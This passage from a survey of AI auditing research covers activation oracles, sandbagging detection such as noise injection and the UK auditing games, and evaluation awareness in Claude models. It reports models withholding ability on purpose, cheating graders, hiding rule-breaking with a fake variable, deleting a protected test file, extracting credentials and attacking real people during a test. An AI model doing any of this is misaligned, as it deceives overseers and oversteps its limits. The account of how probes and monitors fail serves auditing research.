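The fraction scales v to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. The oracle can then accept vectors from different layers, or differences between vectors, without adjustment.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a suspect's system prompt, answering yes/no questions about a text (such as whether a film review was positive), and predicting the words before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracle's training included no model with a hidden behaviour.

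It could still read some of them. It found the word 21% of the time on the secret-word models, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. It did at least as well as the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

The oracle can sometimes recover information that is not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favourite food. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for models without the oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts were only in the weights, so the oracles were not just reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that text, though most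 of their answers were wrong.

The wrong answers are a problem for auditors because the oracle doesn't signal when it is unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists vague answers and the lack of any way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. More training may not solve these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied a related method that generates descriptions of activations. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but results on some of the auditing tests got worse with further training.

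### Training a suspect to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter that makes the suspect model describe its own behaviour. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model M, each with a known behaviour. If Δᵢ is the change that produced copy i, x is a question about unusual habits and y is a correct description of the copy's behaviour, they trained a single adapter A to minimise

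−ln p(y | x) for the model M + Δᵢ + A,

averaged over the copies and questions. Further training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. The auditor then attaches A to a new fine-tuned version of M and asks it the same kind of question.

An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the improvement may be only about one percentage point.

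The adapter was also tested on something closer to a true hidden objective. Anthropic has released a replica of the model from its original audit, built on Llama 3.3 70B, with 52 known behaviours that exploit reward models. Across 100 general questions, the replica reported 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It never reported their shared aim of getting high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer that from the behaviours it listed.

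The list would also have contained errors. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models without the behaviours it was trained on, it often produced false reports of those behaviours, especially on the unmodified base model.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Nearly all these test models come from narrow fine-tuning, in which most or all training examples concern one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training can make the behaviour very easy to discover for anyone who has the base model.

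They ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and compared the residual streams in the middle layer at the first five tokens. For token position j, the average difference is

δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ).

They interpreted this vector by converting it into a list of tokens, using the logit lens and a similar method, and by steering the fine-tuned model with it while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

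An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to investigate 33 test models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of them after sending five prompts to each pair of models, and in 82% without sending any. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject in 39% with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a largely complete description of the fine-tuning for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

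Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When they removed the direction δ from the activations, the fine-tuned models predicted their training data less well, and two of the three models they tested predicted ordinary text better.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. Some models also learned the false facts less thoroughly. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

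### Are the test models too easy?

These traces can help someone checking a narrowly fine-tuned model from a public repository. They also suggest that success on test models may not carry over to a model that acquired an objective during broad training. Anthropic's defection probes raise a similar concern, because they may have relied on an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

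Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether an audit finds a hidden behaviour. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, given the difference between each model and its original, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the relevant examples into the original developers' preference training, and 16.3% when models learned the behaviour by imitating another test model's answers.

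This supports the objection, since the more realistic method generally produced models that were harder to audit. But the experiment complicates Minder and colleagues' advice to add unrelated data. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of related and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four. The best results generally required a reference model, which an auditor of a new frontier model may not have.

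Some researchers argue that easy test models are still useful for ruling methods out, because a tool that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real audit. In one such test, *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow simple decision rules, such as when to buy a car, and checks whether white-box tools help an agent predict the models' decisions.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives reason to doubt that argument's assumption that test models are easier than real ones in every respect. Many released test models have lost some general ability, which can make a tool look worse. When the researchers retrained 80 of *Pando*'s models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, it also tended to work better on those that had kept more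 general knowledge. A tool may therefore fail because a model is damaged, just as it may succeed because a model was narrowly trained.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A more direct check is to look for behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this by measuring how readily a model learns a suspected behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect on blatant examples of it, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. If e(p) is how strongly the behaviour appears afterwards, the measure is

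R = e(p) / e(1).

A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer parameters to show it, so its R should be higher. The choice of p matters because no model learns anything with too few parameters, and they all learn when every parameter is used.

One suspect model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes produces false claims of having run code. Kane and colleagues' own test prompts did not elicit this behaviour, but other researchers had found it through a large automated search for prompts. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, and the same search had found no prompts that elicited either behaviour. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, using examples related to the hidden behaviours rather than examples of the behaviours themselves.

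The auditor has to supply examples of each behaviour, so the method can only test for behaviours the auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

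## Models that withhold a capability

Kane and colleagues measured how little training it takes to bring out a suspected behaviour. Inspectors can do the same for a suspected ability. Developers and governments test models for dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and base safeguards partly on the scores. A high score is good evidence of ability, because a model can't keep getting hard questions right by accident. But a low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it can and is withholding the ability.

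An inspector doesn't need to find a secret input to reveal a withheld capability, as they would with a backdoor, if some other method brings it out. But that method must not teach the model the skill, or the inspector will be measuring the effect of the training rather than what the model could already do.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do the task well. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply part of the skill. A capability is hidden from an inspector who doesn't know any prompt that works. This can happen without anyone intending it. In Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments, for instance, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge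 still had some of it.

### Password-locked models

To get test models with abilities they could verify, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to give its own good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could check how much of that score a method recovers without the password.

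Fine-tuning on one good worked solution often recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and competition mathematics. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the worked solutions, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained well below its own real ability, however many solutions it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used examples from an earlier Claude.

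Without good examples, the inspector can try reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it answers correctly. This recovered most of the ability in coding but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak mathematician that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward.

These models may be easier to unlock than real cases, because fine-tuning can suppress a skill superficially while leaving it intact. In a toy task, models trained from the start to withhold a skill took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models fine-tuned to withhold it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that good demonstrations quickly restored withheld abilities even where reinforcement learning had failed.

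Fine-tuning doesn't always work so well, though. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models, which then averaged 28% and 18% on the test questions. Writing the first words of the answers for the models gave 57% and 50%. Inspectors should evidently also try methods that take little effort.

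### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs no worked examples. Random changes to the weights should lower a model's score if it is performing at full ability. If the model is withholding an ability, the changes may disrupt the withholding before they damage the ability, which raises the score.

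The procedure is simple:

1. Test the model as it is and record its score, b.
2. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and test again.
3. Repeat while raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001.
4. Run the whole sweep five times with different random numbers, and take the best score found, m.

The improvement ratio is

φ = m / b.

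If a model scores 40% at first and 60% at the best noise level, φ is 1.5.

Tice and colleagues mostly made models withhold a capability by telling them to answer incorrectly. They also used two password-locked models and one model with an incentive to do badly. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the ratio for the honest version, then the ratio for the withholding version.

| Model | School science | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | School maths |
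|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.03 / 1.97 | 1.07 / 1.18 | 1.06 / 1.45 | 1.14 / 1.80 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 1.07 / 2.44 | 1.05 / 2.48 | 1.06 / 1.52 | 1.00 / 1.86 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.01 / 1.39 | 1.05 / 1.76 | 1.00 / 1.27 | – |
| Phi-3-small | 1.02 / 1.54 | 1.03 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.51 | – |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.03 / 10.29 | 1.05 / 2.58 | 1.04 / 2.25 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 1.00 / 2.74 | 1.05 / 2.04 | 1.03 / 1.56 | – |
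| DeepSeek (7 billion), password-locked | – | – | – | 1.00 / 5.00 |
| Mistral (7 billion), password-locked | – | 1.01 / 3.12 | – | – |
| Mistral Large, incentive only | – | – | – | 1.08 / 1.52 |

The withholding version has the higher ratio in every pair. A small classifier given only the ratios was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training.

An inspector, however, has no honest version of the model to compare it with, and without one the margin is smaller. The lowest ratio among withholding models is 1.18, and the highest among honest models is 1.14. Honest models have ratios above 1 partly because m is the best of about 500 scores, so chance raises it.

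The most dramatic result, a ratio of 10.29, is also the least useful, because the hidden capability could be detected without noise. That ratio is possible only if the model started below 10%, and guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%. A model that does so much worse than guessing must know many of the answers in order to avoid them.

The Mistral Large case is more interesting because nobody told the model to fail. While looking through files, it found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved only two thirds of 30 easy problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30. But the model had written in its reasoning that it would give wrong answers, so anyone reading the transcripts would also have caught it.

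Later tests were less encouraging. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the noise level on one set of questions and measured its effect on others, so their results depend less on a lucky choice of level. In models told to do badly on general knowledge questions, noise raised the score by 29 percentage points for a Qwen model, 24 for Llama and 9 for Mistral, though the Llama result varied widely between trials. The score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell by 1 point. Two password-locked Mistral models reached only about 16% with noise, although prefilling had shown they could score 50% or more. Jang and colleagues, however, saw a temporary rise in the performance of their withholding models at moderate noise levels.

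### The UK auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which of the models they compared were honest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a blind trial with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size tried to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

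A withholding model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits. It could not train its models against detectors that read their activations. The blue team had the weights and transcripts, plus a small Llama model it knew to be honest. The tests covered reasoning, coding, hard science questions, computer-security challenges and tic-tac-toe.

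In a practice game with simple models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest model. The final game was much harder. In its first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could train them on up to 16 worked examples. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

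| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Withheld ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Withheld ability on the security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small Llama model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. The team's probabilities are likely more extreme than its real opinions, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each honest model.

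#### Transcripts and prompting

The team and its AI assistants read large numbers of transcripts. Cedar made the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes, so nothing in its transcripts looked suspicious. The honest models looked more suspicious. One assistant was suspicious of Baobab because it scored almost exactly 50% on the science questions. Yew was the trusted Llama model with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The team found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to be more capable.

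Most of the first-phase verdicts came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and 16 other instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Oak gained 8 points on the security challenges, which correctly raised suspicion. But irrelevant prompts also helped honest models, each model responded to different prompts, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

#### Probes, noise and features

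The team trained linear probes for deception on true and false statements, as Apollo Research had done. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests. This was probably the best evidence of the first phase, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. The probes also fired on Baobab's double negatives. Maple looked deceptive because the team had calibrated its probe on too few ordinary chats, and the effect vanished with a larger set. On Oak, the probes didn't fire even when the team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored them.

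After the game, once they knew the answers, the researchers tested the models with added noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well. The researchers had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only told to underperform. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but noise also helped it when it had its password and was not sandbagging.

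They also found that some sparse autoencoder features related to errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the two sandbagging models. However, a feature for refusing unethical requests was prominent in the original Llama model during the same tests, although that model refused nothing, and an auditor might well have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging.

#### One worked example

In the second phase, the team fine-tuned every model except Yew repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger Claude model, and kept the checkpoint with the best score. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had been withholding most, which showed the team that it was withholding. The team ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on Oak's security challenges. When the researchers later tried it on those challenges, Oak gained 35 points.

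Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The trusted Llama model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always plays the same way and a model only has to copy the winning moves.

Training on a different task was less reliable. Training on an example from the science test raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points, but examples from other tests had no effect on Oak because it withheld its capability so selectively. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either sandbagger, although it had worked in earlier studies.

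#### What the researchers recommend

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train a model on correct examples of a test, when practical, before relying on its score. This training improves honest models as well as sandbagging ones, because it brings out ability that the model was withholding and ability that testers had failed to draw out. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still want better sandbagging detectors, because a developer who finds deliberate deception would need to respond to it and would want to check that the training had removed it.

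The advice is hardest to follow for open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to write a good example answer. A capable model might also perform well in training and go back to withholding the capability afterwards. The red team had trained a fixed habit into the two sandbaggers in the final game, and a model that decides for itself when to underperform could be easier or harder to catch. The two games involved one blue team and ten models in total, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

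### Released or newly taught?

Suppose a suspect model and an honest model both score 30% on a test. After training on one worked example, the suspect scores 65% and the honest model 40%. The natural estimate of what the suspect was withholding is its gain minus the honest model's:

(65 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 25 points.

The starting scores are invented, but the gains are those of Oak on the security challenges and Baobab on the science questions. Oak's password raised its score by 13 points, so the estimate is nearly twice the amount it was known to be withholding. The difference may be skill that the example taught, or skill that even the password didn't bring out. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points if each of the four scores comes from a separate sample of 100 questions.

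A better-matched honest model would help, ideally one with the same underlying ability as the suspect model. But the inspector is running the test because that ability is unknown.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information training added to a model. Accuracy can't show this, because two models can start with the same score and reach the same final score even if only one had the skill before training. Bringing out a skill the model already has should take much less information from the training examples than teaching it a new one.

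They count this in bits. Just before the model trains on example i, it gives the correct answer some probability pᵢ, and the cost of that answer is −log₂ pᵢ. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. If L is the finished model's average cost on new questions, the excess description length over n examples is

EDL = (−log₂ p₁ − L) + (−log₂ p₂ − L) + … + (−log₂ pₙ − L).

Two models can have identical scores before and after training but very different EDLs. For example, both might start by giving the right option on a four-option test a probability of 25%, a loss of 2 bits, and end at 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits. The first model jumps to 90% after one example, so only that example adds to its EDL, which is about 1.85 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over 100 examples, so its excess loss averages about 0.92 bits per example and its EDL is about 92 bits.

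Real cases will be less clear. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to recover a skill they already had, so unlocking a hidden skill could look like teaching a new one. *Excess Description Length* also includes toy cases in which a single example removes many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. And a model that only had to learn the expected answer format may improve as abruptly as one that was sandbagging. A low EDL therefore suggests that the model already had the skill, but not that the skill was deliberately withheld.

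Inspectors can also use training that conveys little about the task. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that high-quality demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced without them. If the examples come from a weaker model, any skill beyond that model's is unlikely to have been copied from them, though Greenblatt and colleagues found that such examples may leave part of the ability hidden. Random noise is the extreme case because it contains no information about the task. Picking the best of 500 noisy models uses the test answers, but the choice can convey at most log₂ 500, or about 9, bits of information. A large improvement that persists on new questions must therefore come mostly from what the model already knew.

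### Internal signs of withholding

Some researchers have looked for withholding in a model's activations, without first raising its score. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes more complex than the usual linear kind can detect sabotage.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst and colleagues test a method that looks for prompts where a suspect model's activations differ from those of a clean model trained to imitate it. One of their suspects was a sandbagger, a Gemma 2 model that does little better than guess on multiple-choice questions without a password. The group of multiple-choice prompts stood out by more than 12 standard deviations. Detection did not require the password, since an inspector would naturally include such questions.

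The difference shows that the suspect model processes multiple-choice questions unusually, which would point an inspector to the right test. That alone doesn't show that the model knows the answers, because a model trained heavily on multiple-choice questions for an innocent reason might also stand out. The experiment included no honest model trained that way.

Niyigaba and colleagues looked at how attention heads work together. They ran a model on 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and recorded every head's output at the end of the prompt. They linked the 25% of head pairs whose outputs varied together most strongly, and sorted the heads into groups that were closely linked in the honest run.

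Attention heads had fewer links within their own groups when the model was sandbagging, in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups. The effect was small. The average share of possible within-group links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest instructions changed it by up to 0.24 points.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the withheld performance than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. On Llama 3.3 70B, adding this step to a prompt with five worked examples raised the general-knowledge score from 20% to 47%.

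Switching off the selected heads did much less for models with withholding trained into their weights. On the password-locked Mistral models and two sturdier variants, it added at most 1.4 points to prefilling or worked examples. Training small adjustments to those heads worked better, reaching about 52% on both password-locked models, but prefilling or worked examples alone did about as well or better. In the main experiments, the researchers also chose the heads by comparing an honest run with a sandbagging run of the same model. An inspector can tell a model to do badly, but telling a model that is already withholding its ability to do well may not produce the honest run.

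## Internal checks on frontier models before release

In most experiments so far, somebody knew what was hidden in the model and could check the inspectors' answers. A developer about to release a new model doesn't know what, if anything, is hidden in it, so it can't check findings the same way. Anthropic has still used internal methods at this stage and reports the results in its system cards, the long documents it publishes about testing its models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release.

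The audit concentrated on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. During training, the model had begun to say more and more often that it was in a test, and models that say so rarely go on to misbehave. This can make test results misleading. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts. It misbehaves at a rate r₁ when it recognises a test and r₂ when it doesn't. The tester measures

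a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂,

but in real use the rate will be close to r₂. If the model recognises 80% of tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, the tester sees a rate of 2%. A sleeper agent has the same structure, except that here nobody need have planted anything.

Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model to find out whether it sometimes recognised a test without saying so. If it did, testers couldn't get a reliable result by discarding every answer that mentions a test and scoring the rest.

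### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the finished model. On prompts meant to elicit misbehavior, features representing fake or machine-generated content were among those that had strengthened most.

A second comparison exaggerated the differences between two models. If z_new and z_old are the logits that the newer and older models give to a token, the researchers sampled from

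z = z_new + α(z_new − z_old).

The method takes the newer model's logits and adds α times their difference from the older model's. Setting α to 0 gives the newer model, and setting it to 1 doubles every change. With α at 1, a token with a logit of 3 in the newer model and 1 in the older one gets 5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the older model and Sonnet 4.5 as the newer one, the amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5 did. In one scenario, it mentioned testing when Sonnet 4.5 had not.

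To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to it, one at a time. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", using the same subtraction that produced Anthropic's defection probe.

| Test | Mentioned a test | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
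|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one of the invented scenarios, the model played a company assistant that had been leaking trade secrets to students and had a chance to delete the evidence. Normally, the model refused to delete it and said it would be open about what it had done. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so this is some evidence of unspoken awareness that it was being tested. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may just have damaged its ability to reason.

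The best evidence against general damage is a control in which the researchers steered away from ten random features at the same strength and saw no harmful actions. The size of the effect is less certain. Nine harmful actions in 100 prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%, and this was the highest of 14 results, at a steering strength chosen to make effects visible. Anthropic notes that even the worst case did not exceed Sonnet 4's rate, but with 100 prompts, a gap of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

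Another possibility is that the directions carry some of the model's ethical caution as well as its awareness of testing. Anthropic thinks this less likely because the sentence pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of the answers that didn't mention a test would be harmful.

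Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained some, but not all, of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the model's low rate of deception, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025). For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of three tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic said the model recognised the scenarios so often that the results would not represent its behaviour in a real situation.

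### Monitoring Mythos Preview during training

By 2026 the internal checks covered much more. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected sparse autoencoder features related to concerns such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and measured their activations on samples of the model's training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded some, such as those in which the model was only reading about the subject. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

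The monitoring found an episode in which the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work, while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model got around the limits of its tools by opening a program that let it run commands directly. Anthropic sometimes corrected the training problems it found this way, but it never trained the model on the feature readings. That training could have taught the model to avoid triggering the features instead of avoiding the behaviour.

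The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, which is related to the activation oracle and describes single activations in words. In one task, the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable to its script to claim that it hadn't. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". A careful reader could have caught the false variable in the script, but the descriptions also pointed to a likely motive. The researchers did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

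In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading for about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no grader feature. Anthropic leaned toward trusting the verbalizer because the signal appeared on so many tokens, and thought the autoencoder was probably too small. That may be right, but verbalizers can invent details, and in a real audit there is no planted answer to show which tool is correct.

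A feature's effect on behaviour can be hard to interpret even when its meaning is clear. In one session, the model lacked a credential it needed and tried to extract one from another program's memory. Both suppressing and amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour. Suppression worked because the model never came up with the idea, while amplification worked because it classed the action as dangerous and refused. The feature's activity during misconduct therefore doesn't show whether it promotes or inhibits the misconduct.

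The researchers checked individual turns in automated audits for signs that the model was aware of being tested, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the audits involved higher stakes, and real high-stakes work might also look like a test to the model.

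Steering against awareness moderately increased misbehaviour in an early version of Mythos Preview. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. Deception, power-seeking and attempts at self-preservation changed little, and the steered model still behaved better than two earlier Claude models without steering.

### Mythos 5.2 and the 96% figure

Evaluation awareness has since become much more common. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaved perfectly in all of those cases and misbehaved in 10% of the rest, the measured rate of misbehavior would be 0.4%, and a test of 100 prompts would find no misbehavior about two-thirds of the time.

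That is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and even if it does believe so, it may not act differently. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects evaluation awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus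 5.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. This is a fair complaint, because the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had attempted to measure exactly that. A reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of the transcripts can't correct the test results for it.

Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

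### What affected the release decisions

Anthropic mostly cites evidence other than internal audits when it publicly explains its release decisions. It released Sonnet 4.5 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which it chose based on automated tests of dangerous capabilities and comparisons with earlier models. The internal audit was part of a separate alignment assessment, and it supported the company's view that the model was unusually trustworthy. Anthropic also recommended that such audits become a standard part of testing before release.

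Anthropic did not at first release Mythos Preview to the public. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this to the model's ability to find exploitable flaws in nearly all important software. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Both reasons concern what the models could do or were observed doing, rather than anything found in their activations.

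The internal methods had a more direct effect earlier in development, when monitoring Mythos Preview's transcripts led researchers to correct faults in its training.

### Did any of these checks look for planted backdoors?

The internal checks on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview looked for test awareness, deception, cheating and other tendencies that ordinary training might produce, not for planted backdoors as such. In one transcript, features for backdoors and malware were active in an early version of Mythos Preview while it was writing an exploit. The features were responding to that code, so they were not evidence of a backdoor in the model's own weights.

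Comparing the snapshots could in principle reveal planted behavior, and a developer has better reference models for this than any outside inspector. But the researchers compared activations on only a few fixed sets of prompts, which were unlikely to include an unknown trigger. Both snapshots would also contain any poison from pretraining, so comparing them might miss it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This category presumably includes a backdoor planted by an employee or an intruder. The report spends less than a page on this claim and about ten pages on whether Anthropic's models have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's blind audits involved planted behaviour, but in test models rather than release candidates.

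### Outside assessors

A developer that inspects its own model has an interest in the result, but outsiders have usually had much less access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version shortly before release is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Another reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo therefore argues that assessors need to work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

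Anthropic pledged to allow this, and in October 2026 announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar pledge in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November, involve four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens in internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
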